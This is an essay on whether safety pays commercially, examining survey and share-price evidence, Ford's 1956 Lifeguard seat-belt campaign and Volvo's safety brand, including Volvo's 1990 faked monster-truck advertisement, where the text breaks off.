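# Whether safety sells: evidence from cars, aviation and cloud computing, and what it suggests for AI

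## What it means for safety to sell, and how it can be measured

Safety sells if a safer product, or one that buyers see as safer, earns its maker more customers, higher prices or smaller losses than a less safe rival. Companies and policymakers have argued for decades over whether this is true of cars, aircraft and computing services, and now argue over whether it is true of artificial intelligence (AI). If safety sells, companies have a commercial reason to invest in it, and competition pushes them in the direction regulators want. Otherwise, a company that spends more on safety bears a cost its rivals avoid, and the pressure to invest has to come from the law.

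Ford advertised the safety features of its 1956 models, but sales did not increase, and many in the American car industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a museum's entry for one of the advertisements. Yet Volvo built a car brand on safety, and cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, made security a reason to buy. These experiences conflict less than they seem to, because safety can benefit a company financially in several ways.

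### Four ways safety can pay

Safety can win customers. If a family choosing between two similar cars picks the one with better crash protection, its maker's market share (measured, for example, as a share of all cars registered) goes up.

Safety can also let a company charge more. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year whether or not it fits better brakes, but can charge $500 more for each car that has them. Fitting them to every car would bring in an extra $50 million a year, before paying for the brakes. The number of cars sold and the carmaker's share of registrations would not show this effect.

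Other gains stay invisible until something goes wrong. An airline that avoids a crash keeps the passengers and market value it would have lost. How much that is worth depends on what customers do after a failure. If they move from the failing firm to its rivals, which is called switching, the safer rivals profit. But customers may also turn away from the whole industry, which is called spillover, and a careful firm then loses business because of a careless one's accident.

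Finally, safety can let a seller reach buyers who would otherwise refuse to deal with it. A hospital or bank may buy computing services only from suppliers that hold an attestation, which is a statement by an outside auditor or authority that the supplier meets a named security or safety standard. The supplier must meet the standard to win the contract, but may earn nothing extra by exceeding it.

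A company can gain from safety in one of these ways but not in another. Disappointing car sales are evidence about whether safety wins customers, but not about how much a fatal defect would have cost the carmaker or whether a government fleet would have bought its cars if they had no seat belts.

### Why safety is hard to shop for

Buyers can only reward safety that they can recognize, and serious failures are too rare for them to learn much from their own experience. If one airline had a fatal crash once in every million flights and another once in every five million, a passenger who took 1,000 flights in a lifetime would have a 99.9% chance of never being in a fatal crash on the first airline and a 99.98% chance on the second. Even after a lifetime of flying, passengers would have almost no evidence from their own flights that the first airline was five times as dangerous.

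Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them, and Marette, Bureau and Gozlan apply this to safety in *Product Safety Provision and Consumers' Information*. With a search good, the buyer can find out whether the product is safe before buying it, perhaps with some effort or expense. With an experience good, the buyer finds out soon after using it. With a credence good, the buyer never connects the harm to the product, as when a residue in food causes cancer many years later. *The Economics of Credence Goods* similarly defines them as goods whose quality buyers may be unable to observe even after the purchase. A car that has gone ten years without an accident fits that definition fairly well, because its owner still doesn't know how well it would have protected the people inside.

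Marette and colleagues then modeled how much effort a single seller would make in each case, if effort costs money and makes a harmless product more likely. With a search good, the seller makes the full effort when safety is cheap. When safety is expensive, the seller stops below the level best for buyers and seller together (as low as half that level in their equations), because it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. With an experience good, effort falls further because the seller of a safe product has to sell below cost at first to persuade people to try it, and profits only when they come back. With a credence good, the seller makes no effort, buyers expect this, and nobody trades unless a regulation such as a minimum standard, a label or liability for harm gives buyers a reason to trust the product.

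That model has one seller and two periods, so its numbers do not transfer to carmakers or airlines. Its more useful result is that a seller gains less by being careful when buyers can observe less. Outside information therefore matters a great deal in markets for safety. A crash-test rating or an attestation lets buyers compare products before they pay, and news of a crash reaches everyone at once, including people who have never used the product.

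### Surveys and sales figures

Researchers can study whether safety has paid off financially by asking people, looking at what they buy, or looking at share prices, but each kind of evidence can mislead.

Stated preference is what people tell a survey they would buy or avoid. People tend to overstate what they would spend, since answering a survey costs them nothing. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, and found that the hypothetical amounts were 21% too high on average. The gap was wider for more valuable products. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 comparisons from 50 papers and found that the average hypothetical amount was 3.2 times the real one. These averages are too far apart to provide a standard discount for predicting sales from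 survey answers.

The gap also appears among AI customers when it comes to privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about the use of their conversation data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. The concern may be shallow, but Zou favors the explanation that users want privacy and lack the information to act on it. About 60% did not know whether their conversations were used to train the assistant, and knowing this predicted protective steps better than worry did.

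Zou also had users choose between hypothetical plans, and inferred from their choices that keeping human reviewers out of their conversations was worth $11.20 a month to them. Zou treats such figures as relative values, not market prices. Schmidt and Bijmolt's results support that caution, since methods that infer a value overstated real payments by more than direct questions did.

People sometimes pay for safety when they can be sure of getting it. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Their average bid was close to the optimal bid in economic theory, though few real labels come with such a strong guarantee.

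Sales figures avoid the problem that people can tell a survey they value safety without having to pay for it. They show revealed preference, the value that people place on something as shown by their purchases. But nobody buys safety alone. A car comes with a price, a shape and an engine, and any of these can affect sales in the year that its maker adds a safety feature. In 1956 Chevrolet had a new design and a more powerful V-8 engine, which the textbook *Engineering Ethics* gives as the reason it outsold Ford. A buyer who chose the Chevrolet may have cared about safety but cared more about the engine. Sales also can't reveal much about a feature that every rival offers or that the law requires.

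Whether safety appears to sell can also depend on how sales are measured. A carmaker that sells 10% more cars in a year when the whole market grows by 20% has gained sales but lost market share. If it cut prices to sell those extra cars, its share of revenue may have fallen further than its share of cars sold. The best sales evidence comes from times when buyers' knowledge of safety changed and little else did, such as after the publication of a new rating or a crash at one of several similar airlines.

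### Share prices and the event study

After a crash or a scandal, researchers often turn to the stock market, where prices react quickly, while sales may take months or years to show an effect. An event study measures how far a share price moved after an event beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, set out the standard method. Its central quantity is the abnormal return, the part of a share's return that the wider market's movement does not explain:

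abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The actual return is the percentage gain or loss on the share over the day. The market return is the same figure for a broad index such as the S&P 500. Alpha (α) is the share's typical return on a day when the market does not move, and beta (β) is how many percentage points the share typically moves when the market moves by one. Researchers estimate both by fitting a straight line to the share and market returns from a period before the event, for example 120 days, so that the event does not distort the estimates. If news arrives over several days, they add up the daily abnormal returns.

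Suppose an airline is worth $10 billion, with α = 0 and β = 1. One of its aircraft crashes, and that day its shares fall by 2.5% while the market falls by 0.5%. The predicted return is 0 + 1 × (−0.5%) = −0.5%. The abnormal return is therefore −2.5% − (−0.5%) = −2%, a loss of $200 million. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 is a shortcut, which MacKinlay recommends only when necessary, for instance when there are no earlier prices to estimate them from. If the airline's true β were 1.5, the predicted fall would be 0.75%, the abnormal return −1.75% and the loss $175 million.

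One event of this kind is weak evidence. Share prices move for many reasons, and if the standard deviation of the airline's abnormal returns (a measure of their usual spread) is 2%, a 2% drop is ordinary. MacKinlay calculated that, with this spread, a conventional statistical test would detect a true effect of 2% only 17% of the time with one event, but 61% with five and 99% with twenty. If the spread is 4%, as it may be over a window of several days, the test would detect the effect only 61% of the time even with twenty events.

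An event study also needs a specific date, such as the day of a crash. A design flaw that comes to light over months of leaks, hearings and lawsuits has no such date, and investors may have already marked the shares down by the time a regulator rules on the flaw.

Even a well-measured fall in share price reflects all the losses investors expect, including fines, lawsuits and repairs as well as lost customers. To better isolate the lost business, researchers subtract the legal penalties and call the remainder the reputational loss. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used unusually clean data, because British financial regulators in the decade studied normally announced a case only once they had finished it. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct and the fine on the same day. Across 40 such announcements, shares had an average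 abnormal return of −1.68% over three days, and the reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

### Harm to third parties

Third-party harm is harm to people who neither bought nor sold the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car or residents of a street where an airliner crashes. These people have no business to withdraw from the company. Customers could punish the company on their behalf, but share prices give little sign that investors expect them to. In the 26 of Armour and colleagues' cases where the misconduct hurt customers or investors, the average abnormal return was −2.62%. In the 14 where it hurt third parties, for instance through weak controls on money laundering, share prices did not change significantly. That is a small sample, and breaking financial rules is very different from causing a crash, but research on pollution has found a similar pattern. *The Reputational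 Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, which suggests that little of the loss was reputational. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty.

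## Ford's 1956 safety campaign and what the sales figures show

The saying "safety doesn't sell" is famous mostly because of Ford's 1956 advertising campaign, which lasted about six months. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, gives the fullest account of it. Ronan concluded that the saying was wrong and that safety had been very marketable. The department regulates carmakers, and Ronan relied heavily on Ralph Nader, the car industry's best-known critic, and on two doctoral dissertations. But the report includes enough sales figures for readers to check the conclusion.

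### What Ford sold

Researchers at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on crashes and found that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Many drivers in the early 1950s believed they were safer being thrown clear. Ford ran its own research alongside Cornell's, comparing 81 cars with seat belts to 81 cars without them that had been in similar accidents, and found about 60% less injury in the cars with belts.

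Ford called the resulting equipment Lifeguard Design. Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a mirror with a plastic backing to hold the glass in place if it broke, and a steering wheel with its hub six inches below the rim, so that the wheel would give way gradually if the driver's chest hit it. Buyers could add padding on the instrument panel and sun visors for $16. Lap belts were a $9 option, according to The Henry Ford, and a front pair came to about $30 with installation.

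Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so the campaign tested whether safety attracts customers. It provides no evidence on whether a carmaker can charge more for safety.

The equipment did make the cars safer, though perhaps not all of it helped. Ronan cites later Cornell studies in which doors came open up to 60% less often in 1956 Fords and chest injuries fell by half. But Jacobus and Jacobus (2022), in *U.S. Automobile Safety Principles and Strategies of the 1950s and 1960s*, call the steering wheel's results weak. Carmakers later replaced it with a steering column that absorbed the energy of the impact.

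Robert McNamara, the vice president in charge of the Ford Division and later US secretary of defense, sponsored the campaign. Accounts of his motives differ. In one, he needed something to advertise because Chevrolet had restyled its cars for 1956 and Ford had barely changed its own. In another, he believed in the cause. He disliked the industry's emphasis on racing and horsepower, and warned reluctant colleagues that the government would step in if carmakers did nothing. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts* adds the baby boom as a possible reason.

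The dates are consistent with both motives. Ford's safety engineer, Alex Haynes, took his crash research to the company's product planners in February 1954, long before the 1956 models went on sale, so Ford probably didn't develop the equipment just to cover for a dull design. But Ford decided later to spend so much on advertising it, and a dull design would have been a good reason to do that.

### How the campaign ran

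The first newspaper advertisements appeared on September 18, 1955, six days before the cars. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it, about $7.3 million, for safety. Even at the campaign's height, most of the budget went to styling and performance, in roughly equal shares.

One advertisement in The Henry Ford's collection was due to run in *Parents' Magazine* that November. Ford also sent its dealers pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets to display side by side. On live television, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

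Chevrolet advertised horsepower and its wins in stock car races. Its parent, General Motors (GM), had said it would not offer seat belts but reversed that decision by late autumn. Chevrolet then sold belts and padding without promoting them particularly heavily, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*. Ford's rivals also began to mention safety while still advertising speed. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed, on Automobile Print Advertising*, a master's thesis (Gringhuis, 1969), includes Chevrolet's claim that its 225 horsepower gave drivers "extra seconds of safety" and Pontiac's offer of both the greatest "Go" and the greatest safety. Buyers who paid only moderate attention to such ads could have concluded that all new cars were safe and that some were also fast.

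Ford competed well until late December, when GM pulled ahead. In late January 1956 Ford's management told its public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling. The new advertisements came out in March, and by late summer Ford's advertising no longer mentioned safety. But Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* notes that Ford kept the Lifeguard name and features at least through the 1959 models.

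GM's December surge, which alarmed Ford's management, may have included cars that nobody had bought yet. The Detroit Bureau reports that Chevrolet had its dealers register all their unsold cars just before December 31, 1955, to get ahead of Ford in the annual count. However, this is a single account written long afterwards. Registering cars early would also have lowered Chevrolet's registrations in the following months, so it can't explain why Chevrolet kept a substantial lead for the rest of the season.

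### What happened to sales

Ford executives said they ended the campaign because sales were declining. Ford's sales did fall, but so did those of almost every other carmaker, and the size of Ford's decline depends heavily on the measure used.

Ford's factory sales (cars shipped to dealers) fell by 25.5% in 1956, and the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ronan also reports that the industry built 6.08 million cars, 1.05 million (15%) fewer than the year before. Cars built but not yet shipped couldn't explain so large a gap between the two industry declines, so the figures probably cover different twelve-month periods. GM's registrations (new cars that went on the road) fell by 17.6%, which isn't comparable with Ford's 25.5% drop in factory sales. The market shares imply that Ford's registrations fell by about 15%, slightly less than GM's.

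Shares of cars registered avoid most of these problems. Ronan gives them for companies and for brands:

| Share of new US cars registered | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Motor Company | 27.6% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| Ford brand | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Chevrolet brand | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |
| Chrysler Corporation | 16.8% | 15.5% | 18.3% |

In the year of the campaign, Ford's market share rose by 0.8 points, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. It was Ford's best year since 1928 apart from 1954, when Chrysler's share collapsed and Ford gained much of what Chrysler lost. Whatever other effects the campaign had, it did not drive away large numbers of buyers.

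Ronan looks only at company totals, which don't show the most important contest, between Ford and Chevrolet, the GM brand that competed with it on price. Chevrolet gained 3.5 points, nearly three times the Ford brand's gain. GM's total was flat only because its more expensive brands lost share.

Ford's own researchers reviewed the campaign in March 1966 and found an even less flattering pattern. According to Gringhuis, they counted by model year, which runs from the release of one autumn's new cars to the next. The company's market share did not change, the Ford brand's share fell by a fraction of a point and Chevrolet's rose by 2.8 points. Model years suit the question better because calendar 1956 leaves out the campaign's launch in 1955 and includes sales of the redesigned 1957 cars in its last months. Ronan treats Ford's 28.4% share as its position at the end of the model year, but annual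 registration tables usually follow the calendar year.

The researchers nevertheless declared the campaign a success "by every means of measurement". They were writing while Congress was debating whether to regulate car safety, and it suited Ford to have a record of trying to sell safety. Gringhuis thought their conclusion highly questionable, because Ford had lost ground to its closest competitor. In his view the public had some interest in safety, but Ford had built its advertising around it even though buyers cared more about styling and power.

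The timing of Ford's gains is also slight evidence against the idea that safety sells. In February 1956, near the end of the safety advertising, GM had 53.5% of registrations and Ford about 27%. By the end of the model year, after Ford had changed its advertising, GM had about 51% and Ford about 28.5%. In 1957, when Ford's advertisements no longer featured safety, its share reached 30.4% and its main brand overtook Chevrolet. But Ford also had a new design that year, so 1957 is no cleaner a test than 1956.

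Safety could also have won Ford enough customers to pay for the advertising without the gain being visible in these figures. If each extra car earned Ford $200, a number chosen only for illustration, the company would have needed about 36,000 extra sales, or 0.6% of the cars registered that year, to recover its $7.3 million. Chevrolet's share moved nearly six times as much for other reasons.

### Belts, padding and what buyers told surveys

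Orders for optional equipment are better evidence of what buyers wanted, because buyers chose it separately from the car's shape and engine. In November 1956 Ford announced that buyers had ordered padding on 45% of its 1956 cars. In their first years on sale, automatic transmission had reached 25%, tinted glass 6% and power steering 4%. The comparison favors padding, which cost $16, while an automatic transmission cost many times more. Still, close to half of Ford's buyers paid extra for a safety feature that didn't make the car faster and did little for its looks.

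Seat belts sold less well. Ford said that 14% of buyers ordered them, while one of the dissertations that Ronan used puts the figure at 11.2%. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* gives 20%, but neither of the other sources supports that. McNamara told a House subcommittee that Ford had run short of belts. Buckle makers used to supplying 50 a month had orders for 1,000 a day, so some customers who wanted belts may have gone without. McNamara had reason to present his own program as popular, but he could not easily have invented a shortage, because dealers would have known.

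Ronan estimates that 5% to 7% of all buyers of 1956 cars bought belts. Among Ford buyers the share was 11.2%, which implies roughly 3% to 6% for the other brands, so Ford's customers ordered belts about two to four times as often. Advertising probably persuaded some of them. Others may have already wanted belts and gone to Ford to get them, in which case safety won Ford customers, but nobody counted how many did this.

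Even so, at least six in seven Ford buyers turned down a belt offered at cost. Some people feared it would trap them in a burning or sinking car, or thought it would stain their clothes. Buyers also had no easy way to tell a good belt from a bad one. When the testing organization Consumers Union tried 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options.

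Surveys are weaker evidence than orders, but they show that people noticed the campaign. A month after the launch, almost 60% of car owners (55% according to Ford's 1966 review) knew what the safety equipment was for and connected it with Ford. At the Chicago automobile show, 31% of visitors who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason.

Gringhuis found a witness who doubted such answers. John Crawford, later a professor of advertising, had gone to the 1956 show for an agency to find out what interested people. He watched visitors kick tires and admire the styling, and heard little or nothing about safety until he reached the lobby, where researchers in white coats were asking people what was most important about the new cars. Crawford suspected that people said "safety" because it sounded like the right answer. He was recalling the show 11 years later and may have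 seen a different survey, but stated preferences often have this weakness.

In a questionnaire that McNamara released in 1957, 14% of people who had bought a 1956 Ford named safety as their most important reason. That is less than half the Chicago figure, and it doesn't measure how many of those buyers would have bought a Ford anyway.

The same problem affects the boldest claim for the campaign, that it sold about 200,000 more cars than expected. The claim comes from unnamed Ford Division officials, and Ronan took it from Nader and one of the dissertations. Ronan mentions a forecast of more than 1.5 million cars but doesn't say whether it covered the Ford brand, which sold 1.47 million, or the whole company, which shipped 1.67 million. The 14% of buyers who named safety would account for about 206,000 of the Ford brand's sales. The officials may have counted all of them as extra sales, although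 no record explains how they reached their number.

### Why Chevrolet won, and why Ford gave up

Chevrolet's new styling and its V-8 engine, then only a year old, best explain its sales lead. Ford's researchers measured how much people liked each car's styling and found that Chevrolet overtook Ford in 1956 after trailing for three model years. In 1957 Ford regained the lead in styling and took the lead in sales. This evidence comes from Ford, which preferred to blame the styling rather than the safety campaign. But the design changes are documented, and Gringhuis accepted the explanation while rejecting Ford's conclusion.

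The weak market is just as well documented. It explains why Ford sold fewer cars than in 1955, but not why Chevrolet did better than Ford in the same market.

A third explanation covers only the decision to stop the campaign. GM believed that talking about safety would hurt sales of all cars, because it would make people think about crashes instead of the pleasure of driving. Airlines have a similar reason for keeping quiet about safety. The market did shrink in 1956, as GM would have expected, but 1955 had been a boom year, and a fall after a boom needs no special explanation. There seems to be no direct evidence that Ford's advertisements put people off buying cars.

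GM's hostility to seat belts is well documented. It refused to help fund Cornell's research when Ford and Chrysler did. In 1955 a committee of the carmakers' trade association, chaired by GM's safety engineer, concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving". The report stayed unpublished only because Ford and Chrysler would not accept it.

The evidence that GM pressed Ford to end the campaign is much weaker. Ronan repeats Nader's account, in which a GM executive telephoned Ford's vice president for sales in December 1955, with the approval of GM's president, to complain. GM then reportedly appealed to three senior Ford executives who had once worked at GM. The timing fits, but Ronan cites no letter, memo or named witness from either company. Indie Auto's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (2013) quotes a more cautious passage from Nader's book, which attributes the end of the campaign to "an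 internal policy struggle" at Ford, won by people who shared GM's view. Some of Ford's older executives had opposed McNamara from the start, so poor winter sales may have been enough for them to win the argument.

### How one season became a rule

Many accounts of the campaign include a joke usually credited to Ford's president, Henry Ford II: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." The joke has no traceable origin. Curbside Classic gives it without a date or source, and WordDisk's *Lifeguard (automobile safety)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, marks it as needing a citation. It appears in neither Ronan's report nor Gringhuis's chapter on the campaign, although both writers were collecting this kind of material. Henry Ford II may have said it, but it is not evidence of what the company's management thought in 1956.

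Besides Ford's campaign, the industry could point to Nash's experience with seat belts. Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, and a year later it found that only 1,000 had been used. George Romney, who ran Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress in 1957 that customers had asked dealers to take the belts out. But according to Gringhuis, Nash had advertised the belts as a way to hold passengers in place while they slept in its reclining seats, not as safety equipment. It also stowed them under the seat, where some owners never found them.

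Together the two stories became the standard answer to anyone who wanted safer cars. Daugherty recounts for History.com that one engineer told Nader a square foot of chrome sold ten times more cars than the best safety door latch. Eastman's history *Styling vs. Safety* (1984) titles its chapter on the industry's safety research "Safety Doesn't Sell".

Ronan blames Ford's retreat for holding back car safety for almost a decade, and calculates that the delay in adopting seat belts caused 200,000 deaths. That figure is ten times Ford's estimate that belts in general use would save 20,000 people a year. It would be right only if nearly everyone had had belts and worn them from the start, but at most one Ford buyer in seven was ordering them at the time. The true number must have been much smaller, though it could still have been large. Jacobus and Jacobus make the more modest criticism that new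 safety equipment reached buyers very unevenly while it depended on consumer demand and competition.

Some carmakers kept adding safety equipment voluntarily, as Volvo did with its three-point belt in 1959. In the United States, the pressure for safer cars moved to Washington. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, and his staff recruited Nader as an unpaid adviser, according to The Pop History Dig. That November, Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that carmakers knew how to build safer cars but chose to spend their money on style, citing the 1956 campaign as an example. He wrote that Ford's failure to finish first in sales in 1956 had nothing to do with safety.

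GM then hired a private detective, who later testified that his job was to look into Nader's religion and sex life for something that would silence him. When the scheme became public, it humiliated GM and helped the cause of regulation. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and from 1968 federal standards required seat belts in new cars. McNamara's warning to his colleagues came true about ten years after he gave it.

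The industry's advertising adjusted quickly. "If it's safety they want, it's safety they'll get," an unnamed car executive told the trade magazine *Printers' Ink* in July 1966. Gringhuis concluded that Nader's book had influenced legislators, and through them the carmakers, but had no direct effect on print advertisements. The law did not end the belief that safety was bad for business. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 Quotes* includes a complaint that Lee Iacocca, by then a senior executive at Ford, made to President Nixon in a secretly taped meeting: safety had ["really killed all of our business"]. He called shoulder harnesses and head rests a complete waste of money.

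## How Volvo built a brand on safety, and what the brand has earned

The Swedish carmaker Volvo has advertised safety for decades, compared with about six months for Ford, and people who believe that safety sells often cite Volvo as proof. There is good evidence that the public associates Volvo with safety, but much less that this brought the company more customers or higher prices. Volvo has remained small, with less than 1% of new-car sales in the United States even in its record years.

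### The belt that Volvo gave away

In 1958 Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked in Swedish aviation, as its first chief safety engineer. History.com's *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt* reports that the usual belt at the time crossed only the wearer's lap and could cause severe internal injuries in a fast crash. Bohlin added a strap across the chest and anchored the belt at three points, and people could fasten it with one hand. TheCollector's *How Did Nils Bohlin Change the Auto Industry?* dates the first sale of a car with the new belt to August 13, 1959, four days before the American patent application. The US Patent Office issued the patent in July 1962.

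According to The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt*, Bohlin later analyzed 28,000 accidents and found that no front-seat occupant wearing the belt died in a crash below 60 mph, while people without belts died at all speeds. He was judging his own invention, but *Three-point seatbelt inventor Nils Bohlin born* reports that the US road safety regulator also credits seat belts with saving more than 11,000 lives a year nationwide.

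Volvo took credit for the design but let other carmakers use it without paying royalties, an arrangement that Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* calls an "open patent". Volvo Cars says on its website, in *Safety. For Life*, that sharing the patent has saved over a million lives. In 2002 the company gave the same figure for the belt itself. Some carmakers would probably have fitted another kind of belt if Volvo hadn't shared the patent, so sharing it must have saved fewer lives than the belt did.

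A patent normally makes money by excluding rivals or charging them to use the invention, and Volvo gave up both. Exclusive rights might not have been worth much at first. Few of Ford's customers had wanted belts in 1956, and The New Economy reports that the public and the industry were slow to accept Bohlin's version, partly because of rumors about a strap so close to the neck.

Royalties could have been worth more from 1968, when US law began requiring belts in new cars. US patents then lasted 17 years, so Volvo's ran until 1979. Americans were buying roughly 10 million new cars a year, so a royalty of, say, $1 a car would have brought in up to $10 million a year. Rivals could have avoided paying by fitting separate lap and shoulder belts, so the real sum might have been much lower.

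Volvo kept the credit for the belt, though the belt was no reason to choose a Volvo once every new car had a similar one. Buyers can't check for themselves how well a car will protect them in a crash, but a company that gives up money for safety gives them some reason to trust the rest of its engineering. Hagerty writes that the open patent established Volvo as a leader in safety technology. That is plausible, though there seem to be no figures on how many car buyers in the 1960s had heard of the patent.

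### Crash research and advertising

Volvo kept adding to its reputation for safety. It introduced a rear-facing child seat in 1972 and a booster seat for older children in 1978, according to Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations*. Many of its later safety features came from a team that has investigated real crashes since 1970. Volvo's head of engineering told Hogg (2024), in *Struggling Volvo Cars says 'safety is our superpower'*, that in the early days the team went to accident scenes with measuring tapes and assessed the skid marks. Volvo says the team has now analyzed more than 50,000 accidents involving over 80,000 occupants, and credits this work for its whiplash protection and side-impact airbags.

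The crash records are closer to a normal commercial asset than the belt was. Volvo publishes what it learns from them but keeps the database private, to protect the people in the crashes. Rivals can copy a feature once it is on sale, but they would need decades of investigations to build a similar database.

Volvo's advertising was just as persistent. The New York agency Scali, McCabe, Sloves made its American advertisements for 23 years, and by 1990 the account was worth $40 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Agency Steps Down Over Ad Flap* (1990). Even at Volvo's 1986 sales of 120,781 cars, its North American record up to then, that comes to more than $330 a car. Not all of the money went on promoting safety, but in 2011 Tom Libby, an analyst writing for what is now S&P Global Mobility, called safety Volvo's core advantage and said the company had promoted it consistently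 for decades.

### What Americans knew about Volvo

In June 2001, Volvo Cars published direct evidence of its reputation for safety. The polling company Opinion Research had questioned 1,025 Americans between March 29 and April 1. Asked which one car brand came to mind when they thought of safety, 20% said Volvo, 12% Ford, 10% Chevrolet and 6% Mercedes-Benz. When the pollsters offered a list of brands, 41% chose Volvo, 21% Mercedes-Benz, 13% Lexus and 8% BMW.

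Volvo's unprompted 20% is more reliable than its 41% from the list. Lexus scored 13% from the list but 1% or less without it, and Volvo gave no list scores for Ford or Chevrolet, so the list may have contained mainly luxury brands, which would have raised Volvo's score. Ford and Chevrolet had an advantage in the unprompted question because people see their cars so often, but Volvo beat both with a small fraction of their sales.

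People who cared about safety did not necessarily know Volvo's reputation for it. Women were more likely than men to say safety would be among their top three considerations in choosing their next car (89% against 76%), but less likely to name Volvo (16% against 25%). The survey also measured stated preferences rather than purchases, and Volvo published it to promote its cars.

One in five Americans thought of Volvo first, but fewer than one in a hundred new-car buyers bought one. Price must explain much of this gap, since many people who admired Volvo's safety could not afford its cars. Others wanted a pickup truck. A fairer comparison is with other premium brands, but Volvo's share was small there too. It had 5.2% of US premium registrations by private buyers in the first eight months of 2011, up from 4.2% a year earlier, according to S&P Global Mobility.

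### What the reputation earned

If its reputation were the main influence on Volvo's sales, they should have been fairly steady. Instead they rose and fell sharply:

| Year | Volvo cars sold in the US | Explanation given by Volvo or analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 113,267 | Buyers could still deduct sales tax on a car from their income |
| 1992 | About 67,000 | Tax change, recession, old models, Japanese luxury brands |
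| 1999 | 116,692 | New S40 and V40 models, continued success of the S80 |
| 2000 | 123,178 | New S60 model and a renewed range |
| 2003 | 135,023 | New XC90 sport utility vehicle (SUV) |
| 2025 | 121,607 | Difficult market, end of tax incentives for plug-in cars |

Volvo sold only 7% more cars in the US in 2025 than in 1986. The figures for 1986 and 1999 come from The Auto Channel's *Volvo Topples Three Sales Records* (2000), and those for 2000 and 2025 come from Volvo Cars and its US sales report. Work Truck's *Volvo Cars Records Best Year Ever in the United States* (2004) gives the 2003 record.

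Volvo's American sales fell by about 40% in the six years after 1986, while it was still advertising safety. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Volvo, Saab Chase Faster Competitors in US* (1992), a Volvo spokesman blamed the tax change and a recession that had hit white-collar workers, Volvo's main customers. The forecaster Susan Jacobs pointed to Volvo's aging models and to new competition from Lexus, Infiniti and Acura. Whatever the causes, Volvo's reputation for safety was not enough to prevent the fall.

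Volvo's steady reputation for safety can't explain why sales rose in one year and fell in another, but it could have raised them in every year. The XC90 was a large family SUV from a brand known for safety, and it arrived when American buyers wanted SUVs. Some buyers probably chose it because it was a Volvo and others because it had seven seats, so it's hard to tell how much the reputation added to its sales.

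Volvo's worldwide sales grew from 275,000 cars in 1991 to a record 465,866 in 2014, according to Fortune's *Volvo posts record sales as China growth offsets U.S. weakness* (2015). Fortune attributes the record to rapid expansion in China and a recovery in Europe, with U.S. sales still weak. Volvo also changed owners twice in that period. Ford, which had given up on advertising safety in 1956, bought the car business in 1999 and sold it to the Chinese carmaker Geely in 2010.

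There is less evidence on prices. Volvo says that customers will pay a premium for safety, and Hogg describes safety as the main thing buyers get for Volvo's higher prices. But buyers of a premium car also pay for its looks, comfort and status. *Volvo*, a guide to the brand by the American testing organization Consumer Reports, praises the cars' styling, interiors and seats as well as their safety. Volvo's claims don't separate the value of safety from the value of these other features.

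Higher prices didn't guarantee a profit either. Volvo lost $345 million on its cars in 1991, about $1,250 per car sold. Its operating profit rose by 17.5% in 2014, but in the third quarter of 2026 Volvo Cars (2026) reported an operating loss of 3.7 billion Swedish kronor, excluding joint ventures and one-off items.

These results are more consistent with safety appealing to a niche than to the mass market. Americans buy around 16 million new cars and light trucks in a good year, so Volvo needed only about one buyer in 130 to reach its 2025 sales. Many of those buyers could come from a small group who care a great deal about safety and can afford it, such as well-off new parents. Ford needed almost a quarter of the market in 1956. The 14% of its buyers who put safety first were far too few to sustain that share, though they would have been plenty for a company of Volvo's size.

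### The monster truck advertisement

A brand built on safety also has more to lose if its claims turn out to be false. In October 1990 Volvo began showing a television commercial in which Bear Foot, a pickup truck with enormous tires, drove over a row of about ten cars and crushed all of them except a Volvo 240 station wagon. The voice-over said the Volvo had "ruined an otherwise perfect car-crushing exhibition", as Baue records in *Volvo Cars of North America*, and the slogan was "a car you can believe in".

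The production company had faked the exhibition in Austin, Texas, with three used Volvos whose roofs had been reinforced, first with wooden beams and later with steel. Someone had also cut out the roof pillars of the other cars so that they would collapse easily. The Texas attorney general, Jim Mattox, received a tip and sued.

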